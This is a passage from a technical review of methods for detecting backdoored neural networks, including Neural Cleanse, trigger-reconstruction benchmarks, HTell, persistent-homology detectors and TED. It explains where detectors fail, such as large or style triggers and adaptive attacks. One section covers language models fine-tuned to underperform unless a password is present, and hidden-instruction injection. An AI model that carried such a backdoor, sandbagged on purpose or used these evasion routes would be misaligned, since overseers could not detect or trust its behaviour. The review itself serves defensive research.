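The median size is 63. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 12 and 49, so the MAD is 5.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 gives about 8.15. The mask for digit 4 is 49 below the median, and 49 / 8.15 is 6.0. Neural Cleanse would flag only digit 4.

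If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the mask for digit 4 had a size of 50, its index would be 1.6 and the network would pass the test. The test can also miss a backdoor when there are several target classes. If five of the ten masks had sizes of 13 to 17, the median would fall between the small masks and the large ones, and none of the five would have an index above 0.7.

All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the clean versions had an index below 2. In four of the six, the method flagged only the true target. In a face recognition network with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because those classes are easier to reach than the rest, so flagging them is a useful warning. But the customer then has 24 patterns to explain.

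The limits in the invented example also appeared in the experiments. On 32 × 32 pixel traffic signs, the index fell below the threshold once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14, about 19% of the image. Detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 signs had their own triggers. For source-specific backdoors, Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target separately, which would take 1,806 searches for 43 signs.

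Liu and colleagues found much tighter limits when they compared Neural Cleanse against ABS. On a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger that covered more than 6% of the image. For triggers of about that size, its detection rate fell from around 67% with the full training set to 20% with one clean image per class. So the largest trigger it can find depends heavily on the network and the data.

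### When the recovered pattern is not the attacker's

Since the search penalises size, it tends to return less than the whole trigger. Wang and colleagues compared the originals with their reconstructions:

| Network | Original trigger, pixels | Reconstructed mask size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
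| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, where the attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the reconstruction appeared somewhere else and looked different, but it still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

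The difference matters when the customer tries to repair the network. In the network with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstruction. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Anyone who tested the repair with only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was mostly gone. Training the network to ignore the reconstruction instead cut the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

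A recovered pattern may also have nothing to do with the backdoor. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 network and ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. It recovered something close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and a shape that probably represented a wing in the other 40%. For "deer", which had no backdoor, it produced what looked like an antler. Wings and antlers are real features of airplanes and deer, so a pattern that exaggerates them can outweigh the rest of the image.

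The adversarial patch that SentiNet detected on a clean ImageNet network also exploited what the network had learned from unpoisoned data. Researchers call such a weakness a natural trojan when it behaves like a trigger. Neural Cleanse relies on the assumption that attackers plant triggers much smaller than these patterns.

Restricting the search to plausible triggers can help. Some methods require the pattern to form one connected piece, for example by adding a topological penalty. Others search only among realistic images, because a pattern of coloured noise is hard to match to any trigger an attacker might have used.

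### Can people recognise the trigger?

A security team that wants to look for a trigger on real road signs has to know what it looks like. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark to test whether reconstructions are good enough for this. They fine-tuned one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, with backdoors of three kinds:

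- A patch trigger is a small picture, such as a clownfish, pasted at a random place. It measures 64 × 64 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, about 8% of the area.
- A style trigger redraws the whole image in a texture, such as elephant skin.
- A natural-feature trigger is an object that was already in the photograph, such as a fork. The team only changed the labels.

For each method, a separate group of 100 survey participants saw ten pictures made by that method and chose the trigger from eight possible answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best of the nine methods, participants chose correctly 49% of the time on average. TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heat-map methods on images that contained a patch trigger, and most did not reliably locate it better than a simple edge detector, which does not use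 the network.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used the same network, held at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. The network contained 16 backdoors. Entrants knew the triggers of 12 and had to produce pictures or captions from which 100 people could recognise them. They also had to guess the other four triggers. Since everyone knew that the network had backdoors, the competition tested reconstruction rather than detection.

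FEUD, an entry from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, works in three stages. It first optimises a patch that produces the target class, with penalties for noisy patterns and for resembling the target class itself. A model trained on images and captions then describes the patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures, redraws the patch with the help of the description. Reese and colleagues give the recognition rates:

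| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | Share of people who recognised FEUD's reconstruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | 82–100% | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Natural feature | 31–43% | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

The average for style triggers is exactly what guessing would give. The overall average of 45% earned second place but is below the earlier record of 49%.

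The winning entry, RFLA-Gen2 by Yun and colleagues, beat that record. It trains an image generator to draw patches that make the network assign pictures to the target class but don't look like that class themselves. It also uses differences between the backdoored network's predictions and a clean network's. The team then kept the patches that worked best. They guessed that the four secret triggers were a wooden spoon, carrot, chair and flowerpot, and the answers were spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant.

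TextCAVs was the only other entry to find all four, and it came third in the survey according to *Challenges and Prizes*, the results page of the organisers, MIT CSAIL. It translates words such as "carrot" into directions in the network's activation space and measures how strongly each direction affects the target class. Its output is a list of words rather than images, showing those with a stronger effect in the backdoored network than in an ordinary one. This works well if the trigger is something with a name and the defender has a clean network for comparison. Anyone can download a clean ImageNet network, but a customer with a custom road-sign network may have nothing similar.

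### Why patches are easier than styles

The form of FEUD's search probably explains why it failed to recover the elephant-skin trigger. The backdoor was not weak, since the trigger worked on every image. A patch replaces some pixels with the same colours in every image, so one mask and one pattern can describe it exactly. The search for a patch also gets consistent feedback, since a change that helps on one image usually helps on the others.

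Style transfer changes each pixel in a way that depends on the picture, so no single pattern can reproduce it on all images. The search instead finds some other pattern that leads to the target class. FEUD's captions suggest that the reconstructions came to resemble the target class despite the penalty against this. For elephant skin, whose target class was ice cream, the caption described a plate of food with a banana. For the jaguar style, whose target was a breed of dog, it described a dog standing in grass.

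Style triggers also undermine the size test, because a mask that covers the whole picture looks much like the masks of clean classes. Even a correct reconstruction wouldn't stand out. ABS can search for a simple filter applied to the whole image instead of a patch, and Liu and colleagues recovered a photo filter this way. But a filter that recolours every pixel by one rule is simpler than a style that redraws textures.

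Semantic triggers depend on what a picture shows. FEUD recovered three of the four objects used as triggers very well, even though these backdoors worked on fewer than half of the images. It failed on the apple, where its caption mentioned a blue and green object in someone's hands and only 3% of people chose the right answer. A picture of an object such as a sandwich fits into a patch, and people recognise it immediately. A trigger such as "photographed at dusk" has no object to paste, so it would probably be as difficult to recover as a style.

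The reconstructions were also worse for the two patches that worked on only one source class, the green star and the strawberry, than for the clownfish and the smiley. Four patches are too few to be sure that the restriction to one source class was the reason.

A diffusion model will make even a wrong guess at the trigger look realistic, so the customer should paste the final picture onto clean images and measure the attack success rate again. Testing the picture on an ordinary network as well would show whether the association is unusual. Most ImageNet networks probably connect forks with food, but that would not explain why adding a fork makes a network classify a photograph as a cicada.

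### Probing the classifier head with random numbers

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, but it is slow. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face network with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, from May 2026, presents HTell, a check that needs much less computation.

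HTell uses only the head of the network, the last few layers that turn a vector of features into class scores. It feeds random vectors into the head and averages the probability that each class receives:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ,ᵢ

where pₙ,ᵢ is the probability of class i for the nth random vector. The reasoning is that the target class has to win whenever the trigger's features are present, whatever the other features are. Training for this tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so more of the random vectors should land there. HTell flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target. In one experiment with ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, while an even spread would give each class 0.1.

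The paper describes HTell as data-free because it needs no images, but it does need reference models to set the threshold and choose the kind of random vectors for each architecture. The team used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this. On one architecture, switching from normally distributed to uniform random numbers lowered the detection rate from 98% to 57%.

In the main test, with 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored networks and falsely flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking 13 milliseconds per network. On a smaller set, Neural Cleanse detected about 56% of the backdoored networks and falsely flagged about 15% of the clean ones. The 56% is based on the results for each dataset, because the paper's overall figure of 47% is lower than any of them. Most of the attacks in that set did not use small patches, which Neural Cleanse was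 designed for, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

If HTell screened 1,000 networks of which 20 had backdoors, these rates would give about 20 correct alarms and 21 false ones. The main test used familiar architectures and mostly a poisoning rate of 10%. In a separate test at 1%, HTell still detected 43 of 48 backdoored networks. Clean-label backdoors and backdoors with many targets may not produce a single dominant class, so the team checked for these by comparing the whole profile of averages with that of clean networks. This variant detected 98% of the clean-label backdoors and falsely flagged 10% of the clean networks, but it can't identify the target class. The standard version's detection rate fell to between 5% and 54% against attacks designed to evade the check.

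HTell does not recover a trigger. After an alarm, the customer could run trigger inversion on the flagged class, and on 100 other randomly chosen classes to see what mask sizes are normal. On the face network, this would take about 25 minutes instead of 5.2 hours.

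## Comparing networks by the topology of their neuron correlations

ABS tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss a backdoor that works only when several neurons activate together. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measures how closely the activations of each pair of neurons rise and fall together, including pairs in distant layers. It then checks whether the overall pattern of correlations resembles that of networks known to have backdoors.

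The most interesting pattern is a loop, a ring of neurons where each correlates strongly with the next but only weakly with those on the far side. What counts as a strong correlation differs between networks, so any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary. Persistent homology avoids this problem by trying every cut-off and recording which structures last as the cut-off changes. The method comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces and holes.

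### Four neurons in a ring

If we define the distance between two neurons as 1 minus their correlation, neurons that respond alike are close together, whatever layers they are in. For example, in a ring of four neurons, A, B, C and D, neighbours might have a correlation of 0.6 and opposite pairs (A with C, B with D) a correlation of 0.3. The distance is then 0.4 between neighbours and 0.7 between opposite neurons.

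A threshold rises gradually from 0, and two neurons are joined by an edge when it reaches the distance between them. When three neurons are all joined to one another, the triangle between them is filled in.

- Below 0.4, there are no edges, so the four neurons are four separate components.
- At 0.4, the four edges around the ring appear. Three of them are enough to connect all the neurons, so three components merge into the first. The fourth edge closes the ring. No three neurons are all joined yet, so the ring is an empty loop.
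- At 0.7, the two diagonals appear. Triangles now fill the ring, and the loop disappears.

The birth of a component or loop is the threshold at which it appears, and its death is the threshold at which it disappears. Its persistence is the difference between the two.

| Structure | Birth | Death | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | never | unlimited |
| Three other components | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 each |
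| Loop | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If opposite neurons also had a correlation of 0.6, all six edges would appear at 0.4 and triangles would fill the ring immediately, so the loop would have a persistence of 0. A loop lasts only if opposite neurons are clearly less correlated than adjacent ones.

The growing collection of points, edges and triangles is called a Vietoris–Rips filtration. A persistence diagram plots each structure as a dot, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other, so the loop above is a dot at (0.4, 0.7). Dots near the diagonal, where birth equals death, represent structures that vanish almost as soon as they appear, and researchers usually treat them as noise.

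To compare two networks, we need a distance between their diagrams. The bottleneck distance pairs each dot in one diagram with a dot in the other, or with a point on the diagonal if there is no suitable partner. In symbols, it is

d(X, Y) = min over pairings γ of max over dots x of ‖x − γ(x)‖∞

where ‖x − γ(x)‖∞ is the difference in birth or the difference in death, whichever is larger. The distance is therefore the largest move that the best pairing requires. If a second network has a loop from 0.5 to 0.7, its loop diagram is 0.1 away from the first. If a third network has no loop at all, the dot at (0.4, 0.7) has to move to the diagonal. The nearest point is (0.55, 0.55), so the distance is 0.15, or half the loop's persistence.

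Persistence diagrams are also stable. If no correlation changes by more than 0.02, the diagram moves by at most 0.02, so small measurement errors cannot create a long-lived loop.

### From correlations to a detector

For each network under test, Zheng and colleagues

1. take a few clean images and make many copies of each, changing one random pixel in each copy to a random value,
2. run the copies through the network and record the activations,
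3. compute the correlation between every pair of neurons,
4. build the filtration and its persistence diagram,
5. summarise the diagram in 12 numbers, and
6. pass these numbers to a small neural network that classifies the tested network as clean or backdoored.

The correlation between neurons i and j is

ρᵢⱼ = Ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ) / √( Ψ(vᵢ, vᵢ) Ψ(vⱼ, vⱼ) )

where vᵢ lists the activations of neuron i on all the inputs, and Ψ averages some measure of agreement over those inputs. If Ψ averages the products of activations measured from their means, ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The distance 1 − ρ runs from 0 for neurons that always move together to 2 for neurons that always move in opposite directions.

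The altered copies, which contain no deliberate trigger, substitute for data that the customer doesn't have. With only five clean images, each neuron would have five activations, and many neurons would appear to correlate by chance. Thousands of copies give a steadier estimate of the correlations, although they only show how neurons respond to tiny local changes in those five images.

The 12 numbers include the highest persistence of any loop, the average death of the components, and the average midpoint between birth and death. The paper refers readers to its supplement for the full list, but the list isn't there.

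The method needs white-box access, a few clean images and a large set of reference models to train the classifier. It does not require a guess about the trigger's size or target class, but it does not reveal them either, so the customer gets only a score.

### Strong links between shallow and deep layers

Before building the detector, Zheng and colleagues checked whether backdoored networks have a different topology from clean ones. They trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits, gave every network a mixture of clean and triggered images, and computed each network's diagrams.

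The backdoored networks differed from the clean ones in two ways, both significant at the 99% level. Their components merged at smaller distances, so their neurons were more correlated on average. They also had a loop with higher persistence. In the examples the team drew, this loop contained a strong link between a neuron in a shallow layer, near the input, and one in a deep layer, near the output. The team reports that such links hardly ever appeared in the most persistent loops of clean networks.

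They suggest that the shallow neuron detects the trigger and the deep one helps produce the target class, which would make the two strongly correlated. For example, suppose 20 of 100 test images carry the trigger and another 8 really belong to the target class. A shallow neuron that responds to the trigger's shape is active on the 20 triggered images. In the backdoored network, a deep neuron for the target class is active on all 28 images, so the correlation between the two neurons is 0.80 and their distance is 0.20. In a clean network, a shallow neuron might respond to the same shape, but the deep neuron is active on only the 8 genuine images, so the correlation is −0.15 and the distance is 1.15.

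The link is part of a loop if the two neurons are also connected indirectly, through correlated neurons in the layers between them. In the ring of four, A could be in a shallow layer, B and C in middle layers and D in a deep one. The edge from D back to A would then be the long link.

A more systematic test in the supplement gave weaker results than the drawings suggest. For each network, Zheng and colleagues took the 500 most persistent loops, found the link in each loop that crossed the most layers, and averaged these lengths. The average was higher for backdoored networks, with a p-value of 0.017, but only about 10 of the 70 had clearly longer links than the clean networks. The team says it doesn't yet understand how these ten differ from the rest. A similar test on the links that merge components gave a clearer difference, with a p-value below 0.001.

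A long link alone can't serve as a test for backdoors, because it would miss about six in seven backdoored networks. The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues reproduces the drawing of one clean and one backdoored network and describes the link as a general property of backdoored networks, a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The result may be weak partly because every input in this test carried the trigger. A neuron that detects the trigger would then be active on every input, and Pearson correlation depends on changes in activation. In the main study, only some images carried the trigger, which should make the link easier to see.

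The drawings also depend partly on the algorithm, because a loop in a persistence diagram doesn't correspond to a single route through the network. The edge that closes the loop is fixed, but there may be several ways around the rest of it. The team used the same algorithm for clean and backdoored networks, so the algorithm doesn't explain the difference between them. However, the drawn route may not be the backdoor's mechanism.

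### Backdoor or local trigger?

The clean networks had the same architecture and received the same triggered images, so the difference in topology must come from training. This does not show whether long links are typical of backdoors in general or only of those with small, simple triggers.

All the backdoored digit networks had the same kind of trigger, a small mark shaped like a reversed λ in a corner of the image. Early layers can recognise such a mark, and Zheng and colleagues' explanation for the link depends on this. If the trigger were a fork somewhere in a photograph, the network would probably need several layers to recognise it, so any link would start deeper and cross fewer layers. This would fit the results of Gu and colleagues, who found trigger filters in the first layer of their digit network but not of their road-sign networks.

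A long link could also appear in a network that nobody has backdoored. If a network learned to rely on doctors' pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, a shallow neuron that responds to ink would correlate with a deep neuron for "malignant".

Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations. One would test backdoored networks whose triggers are not local, such as a change of style, and the other would test networks without backdoors that have a strong natural shortcut. Without these experiments, the link suggests at most that the network's output depends heavily on some simple feature.

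It is also unclear whether the detector uses the links. In practice it is given only the altered clean images, which don't contain the trigger. The team repeated its comparison of the 140 networks with such images and still found significant differences in the average death of components and the highest persistence of loops. But the team measured the length of the links only with triggered images, so the detector may be responding to a general increase in correlation instead.

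### How well the detector works

Zheng and colleagues trained between 111 and 140 networks for each of five tests, about half of them backdoored, and used two sets from the first round of TrojAI. They trained the detector on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table gives the average AUCs. Besides Neural Cleanse, it includes universal litmus patterns, which uses reference models to learn a few test images that clean and backdoored networks respond to differently. "Correlations only" is a classifier that uses eight simple statistics of the correlation matrix instead of its topology.

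| Networks | Neural Cleanse | Litmus patterns | Correlations only | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.62 | – | 0.87 |
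| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 |

On the first four sets, the topological method did much better than the others. The comparison with litmus patterns is particularly useful because that method also learns from reference models. The comparison with plain correlations suggests that the diagrams contain information missing from the eight statistics, although better statistics might narrow the gap.

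But these sets made detection fairly easy. Within each set, the backdoored networks had the same type of trigger, and the detector learned from networks made the same way as the test networks. The test sets were also small. A fifth of 120 networks is 24, about half of them backdoored.

TrojAI's first round was more varied. Its networks classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes, and the triggers are randomly shaped polygons added to between 5% and 50% of the training images. The AUC fell to 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets. The detector classified 62% of the DenseNets correctly, compared with 63% for litmus patterns, so topology had no clear advantage on these networks.

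DenseNets may be harder because each layer within a block sends its output directly to every later layer in it. Even a clean DenseNet could therefore have strong correlations between distant layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the detector reached 0.93 on the team's own DenseNets.

In the clean-label experiment, the topological detector had a perfect AUC, but so did the classifier that used only plain correlations. The difference between clean and backdoored networks was large enough to detect without topology.

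This clean-label test is also the only new row in the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The other AUCs match those in the June 2021 preprint. The published abstract describes shortcuts as running from shallow to deep layers, which is closer to what the team measured than the preprint's "from input to output layers".

### Two theorems

The preprint states two theorems, one about the existence of a topological difference and one about sampling. The published version calls the first a proposition and the second a theorem.

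The existence result concerns an artificial classification problem in which each input is essentially a pair of numbers. The sign of the first number determines the class, and a positive second number acts as a trigger that swaps the two classes. Zheng and colleagues set by hand the weights of two small networks, each with eight hidden neurons. The clean network uses only the first number, while the backdoored one must combine both.

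In the clean network, the neurons fall into two groups with identical responses, and no loop forms. In the backdoored network, the eight neurons form a ring. The correlations in the proof imply that the ring closes at a distance of 0.42 and fills at 1.33. The paper states that the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is at least 0.9, but this appears to be the loop's persistence, which is 0.91. Under the definition in the supplement, removing a loop contributes only half its persistence, so the bottleneck distance is about 0.46, which still clearly separates the two networks.

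The result shows that at least one backdoored network has a different topology from a clean one. It doesn't imply that training would produce these weights, or that other backdoored networks have similar loops. Zheng and colleagues say that the example only demonstrates feasibility and need not resemble real data.

The sampling theorem is about how many inputs we need for an accurate diagram. For N networks with at most m neurons each, it is enough to have

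n ≥ 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

independent inputs per network. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated diagram lies within a bottleneck distance ε of the diagram we would get from unlimited data. R is an upper limit on the measure of agreement between two activations, and r is a lower limit on each neuron's average agreement with itself.

The proof is that enough inputs bring every estimated correlation close to its true value, and because persistence diagrams are stable, the estimated diagram is then close to the true one. Even in the most favourable case, where R and r are both 1, the bound requires about 36,000 inputs per network for 140 networks with 1,496 neurons each, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer inputs may be enough in practice.

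Zheng and colleagues describe the theorem as a check that their observation was not a fluke. It guards against a fluke in the choice of images, but not in the choice of networks, triggers or architectures. It also assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the population of interest. Thousands of altered copies of a few clean images can give an accurate diagram for such copies, but that diagram may differ from the one for road signs in general.

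### The cost of joining every three neurons

Persistent homology becomes expensive because the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of points. For m neurons, the full filtration contains

m + m(m − 1)/2 + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6

points, edges and triangles. With 1,496 neurons, this is 558 million.

Zheng and colleagues report in the preprint that computing a diagram of this size and extracting the loops took an average of 28 seconds per network on a single processor core, in a machine with 250 GB of memory. The slowest cases they list took about two and a half minutes. The times varied because the program can discard all edges longer than the largest death, which removed over 99% of the triangles in some networks.

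That is quick compared with the hours that Neural Cleanse can take on a network with many classes, but 1,496 neurons is few. If each position in each channel counts as a neuron, one early layer of an ImageNet classifier can have several hundred thousand, and even 100,000 neurons would form about 167 trillion triangles.

In practice, researchers have to sample. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes a method from work on predicting how well networks perform on new data. The method draws several random samples of images and neurons, with more active neurons more likely to be selected, then combines statistics from the resulting diagrams.

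This way of sampling could be a poor choice for detecting backdoors, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger is inactive on clean images and so would be among the least likely to be sampled. Sampling neurons uniformly would avoid this bias but would still miss most of a small group of trigger neurons in a large network.

The need for reference models is another drawback. A customer with an unusual road-sign network may have to train a hundred or more similar networks, half of them with backdoors, before computing any diagrams. A customer who can do that could probably also train a replacement for the suspect network, unless the supplier has data the customer lacks.

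### Reconstructing a trigger in one piece

Persistent homology can also help with trigger inversion. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the mask of a candidate trigger instead of to the network's neurons. Neural Cleanse penalises large masks, but a small mask can still consist of pixels scattered across the image. A trigger such as a sticker is a single connected patch, so Hu and colleagues add a penalty for masks made of several disconnected pieces.

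Think of the mask as a landscape, with the value at each pixel as its height. As a water level falls from the top, islands appear at the peaks and merge at the passes between them. An island's birth is the height of its peak, and its death is the height of the pass where it joins an island with a higher peak. The penalty is

L = Σ (birth − death)²

summed over all islands except the most persistent one. Suppose a mask has peaks at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The second island joins the main one at 0.2, and the third joins at 0.3. The penalty is then (0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.20.

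To reduce this penalty, the search lowers the smaller peaks or raises the passes between peaks, so the extra pieces vanish or join the main patch. The penalty does not restrict the patch's shape or size, although a separate term discourages large masks. Not every trigger is a single patch. The trigger in the clean-label test by Zheng and colleagues had marks in all four corners, so the penalty would hinder its reconstruction.

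Unlike Neural Cleanse, which searches separately for each possible target class, the method also looks for any pattern that changes the network's original prediction. Because the first pattern may lead to the wrong class, it searches three times for each image and favors candidates that differ from the earlier ones. A classifier then uses the candidates' size, shape and effect to estimate whether the network has a backdoor. Like the detector based on neuron correlations, this classifier learns from reference models.

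Hu and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI Round 4 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

These results are strong, but most of the improvement comes from parts of the method other than topology. In Round 4, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 without the topological penalty, and to 0.85 when the method searched for only one candidate. Even without the penalty, the method far outperformed Neural Cleanse and ABS, which don't train a classifier on reference models.

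The penalty seems to help a little. In six repeats of the Round 4 test, with between 25 and 800 reference models, the full method beat the version without the penalty every time, by 0.03 to 0.06. Each difference is about as large as the variation between repeated tests, but six wins out of six would be surprising if the penalty had no effect. The penalty also cut the search from about 50 steps to 30, because there are fewer connected masks to consider.

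The number of reference models mattered more. The AUC was 0.77 with 25, 0.84 with 100 and 0.92 with 800. A customer who can obtain only a few dozen reference models should therefore expect a much weaker detector than the one behind the headline figures.

### Later work on language models

Very little work since then has applied persistent homology to backdoored models. Recent papers use it on language models for other purposes. *TIPS* (2026) studies ill-posed questions by treating each question's tokens as points and examining their topology. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) treats the attention patterns of a model's components as points. TED, a backdoor detector, has "topological" in its name but follows an input's nearest neighbours and does not use persistent homology.

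One exception is *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* by Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B to perform badly on a set of questions unless the prompt contained a password. The password is the trigger, but it restores an ability instead of causing a failure.

Each of their points represents a prompt rather than a neuron, and is the activation vector of the prompt's last token at a given layer. The team compared the cloud of prompts with the password to the cloud without it. In LLaMA, loops appeared at smaller distances with the password in all five layers they list. In Mistral, the same was true of the first and eighth layers, but loops appeared at larger distances with the password in the sixteenth, twenty-fourth and thirty-second.

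Fay and colleagues conclude that attacks leave a consistent signature across models, types of attack and layers. The Mistral results don't fit this, at least for backdoors. A defender who expected the same direction as in LLaMA would have misread the deeper half of Mistral.

The team knew the password and used it to divide the prompts, so the experiment did not test detection either. The paper's best accuracy figures come from a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads. A classifier based on topology was always right on this attack, but it classified groups of 4,096 prompts at a time. In Mistral, a simple linear classifier got at least 99.5% of single prompts right. Classifying single prompts is harder, and it is more useful to an operator who has to decide about each prompt as it arrives.

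An unusual input may also change the topology of activations without any attack. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) took ResNet-18 classifiers with no backdoor and gave them images from datasets not used in their training. The topological structures in the activations persisted longer on average than those for familiar images. A random password also makes a prompt unusual, so a fair test would compare the password with equally unusual strings that have no special effect on the model.

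## Following an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer

In the last hidden layer, the activations of a stop sign with a yellow sticker may be very close to those of a speed limit sign. But the image shows a red octagon, so in the early layers its activations should be closer to those of other stop signs. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, use this difference between layers to check inputs one at a time. Their method, TED, records at each layer how close an input's activations are to those of clean images of the class the network predicts.

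TED is topological only in the sense that it depends on which points are near each other. Unlike persistent homology, it doesn't identify loops or connected components.

TED suits the operator of a deployed model. It needs white-box access and some clean, labelled images, but no training data and no examples of triggered inputs.

### A sequence of ranks

The operator first runs the clean images through the network and stores their activations at each layer. When a new input arrives, TED

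1. notes the class that the network predicts,
2. sorts the clean images at each layer by their distance from the input,
3. records the position of the first image from the predicted class, and
4. checks whether the resulting sequence of ranks is unusual.

With N layers, the sequence is

[K₁, K₂, …, K_N]

where K₁ is the rank in the first layer, and so on. If the nearest clean image belongs to the predicted class, the rank is 1. Mo and colleagues use ranks because distances in different layers aren't comparable. A layer with 100,000 activations will usually have larger distances than one with 500, but a rank of 1 means the same in both.

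Here is an example with five layers and 60 clean images, 20 each of stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The ranks are invented. The network labels both inputs "speed limit".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speed limit sign | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 24 | 22 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

In the first layer, all 20 clean stop signs and three warning signs are closer to the stickered sign than any speed limit sign is, so its rank is 24. By the fifth layer, its nearest neighbour is a speed limit sign. A method that used only the fifth layer's ranks could not distinguish the two inputs.

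To identify unusual sequences, TED computes the same sequence for each clean image, leaving that image out of its own ranking. Suppose the average clean sequence is (3, 2, 2, 1, 1). The squared distance from this average is 2 for the clean sign and 1,035 for the stickered one. TED's actual outlier detector uses principal component analysis, which also accounts for how ranks in different layers normally vary together. By default, the detector sets its threshold so that 5% of the clean images lie beyond it.

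### TED against source-specific triggers

Mo and colleagues tested TED on SSDT, an attack of their own that is both source-specific and sample-specific. The trigger worked on more than 98% of images from the source class. TED had 20 clean images per class for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 in total for German traffic signs. The table shows the share of triggered images that each method flagged:

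| Triggered images | TED | Beatrix | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, source class | 100% | 82.5% | 44.0% |
| Digits, other classes | 1.3% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, source class | 100% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, other classes | 4.0% | 46.7% | 5.0% |
| Traffic signs, source class | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, other classes | 0.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |

All three methods flagged between 4% and 6% of images without a trigger. SentiNet caught less than 7% of the source-class images, and STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, caught less than 1%.

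Mo and colleagues count flagged images from the other classes as false positives, even though they contain the trigger, because it has no effect on those classes. This explains much of TED's advantage in their overall scores and, on traffic signs, nearly all of its advantage over Beatrix, which also caught every image that set off the backdoor. But an operator would probably want to know that somebody is sending images with a trigger, even when it has no effect.

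TED performed about as well as Beatrix and SCAn on the attacks they were designed for. Against an attack with a different trigger for each image, it caught 91.6% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for Beatrix, but fewer of the inputs it flagged were clean. Against TaCT, the source-specific attack by Tang and colleagues, it caught 99% on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 2.0%, compared with 0.5% for SCAn. On traffic signs, the false positive rates were 0.9% for TED and 1.1% for SCAn. TED also works from the first triggered input, while SCAn needs about 50.

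TED's results were weaker in three other tests:

- On a face dataset with 83 people, the AUC against SSDT was 0.93, even with 200 clean images per person.
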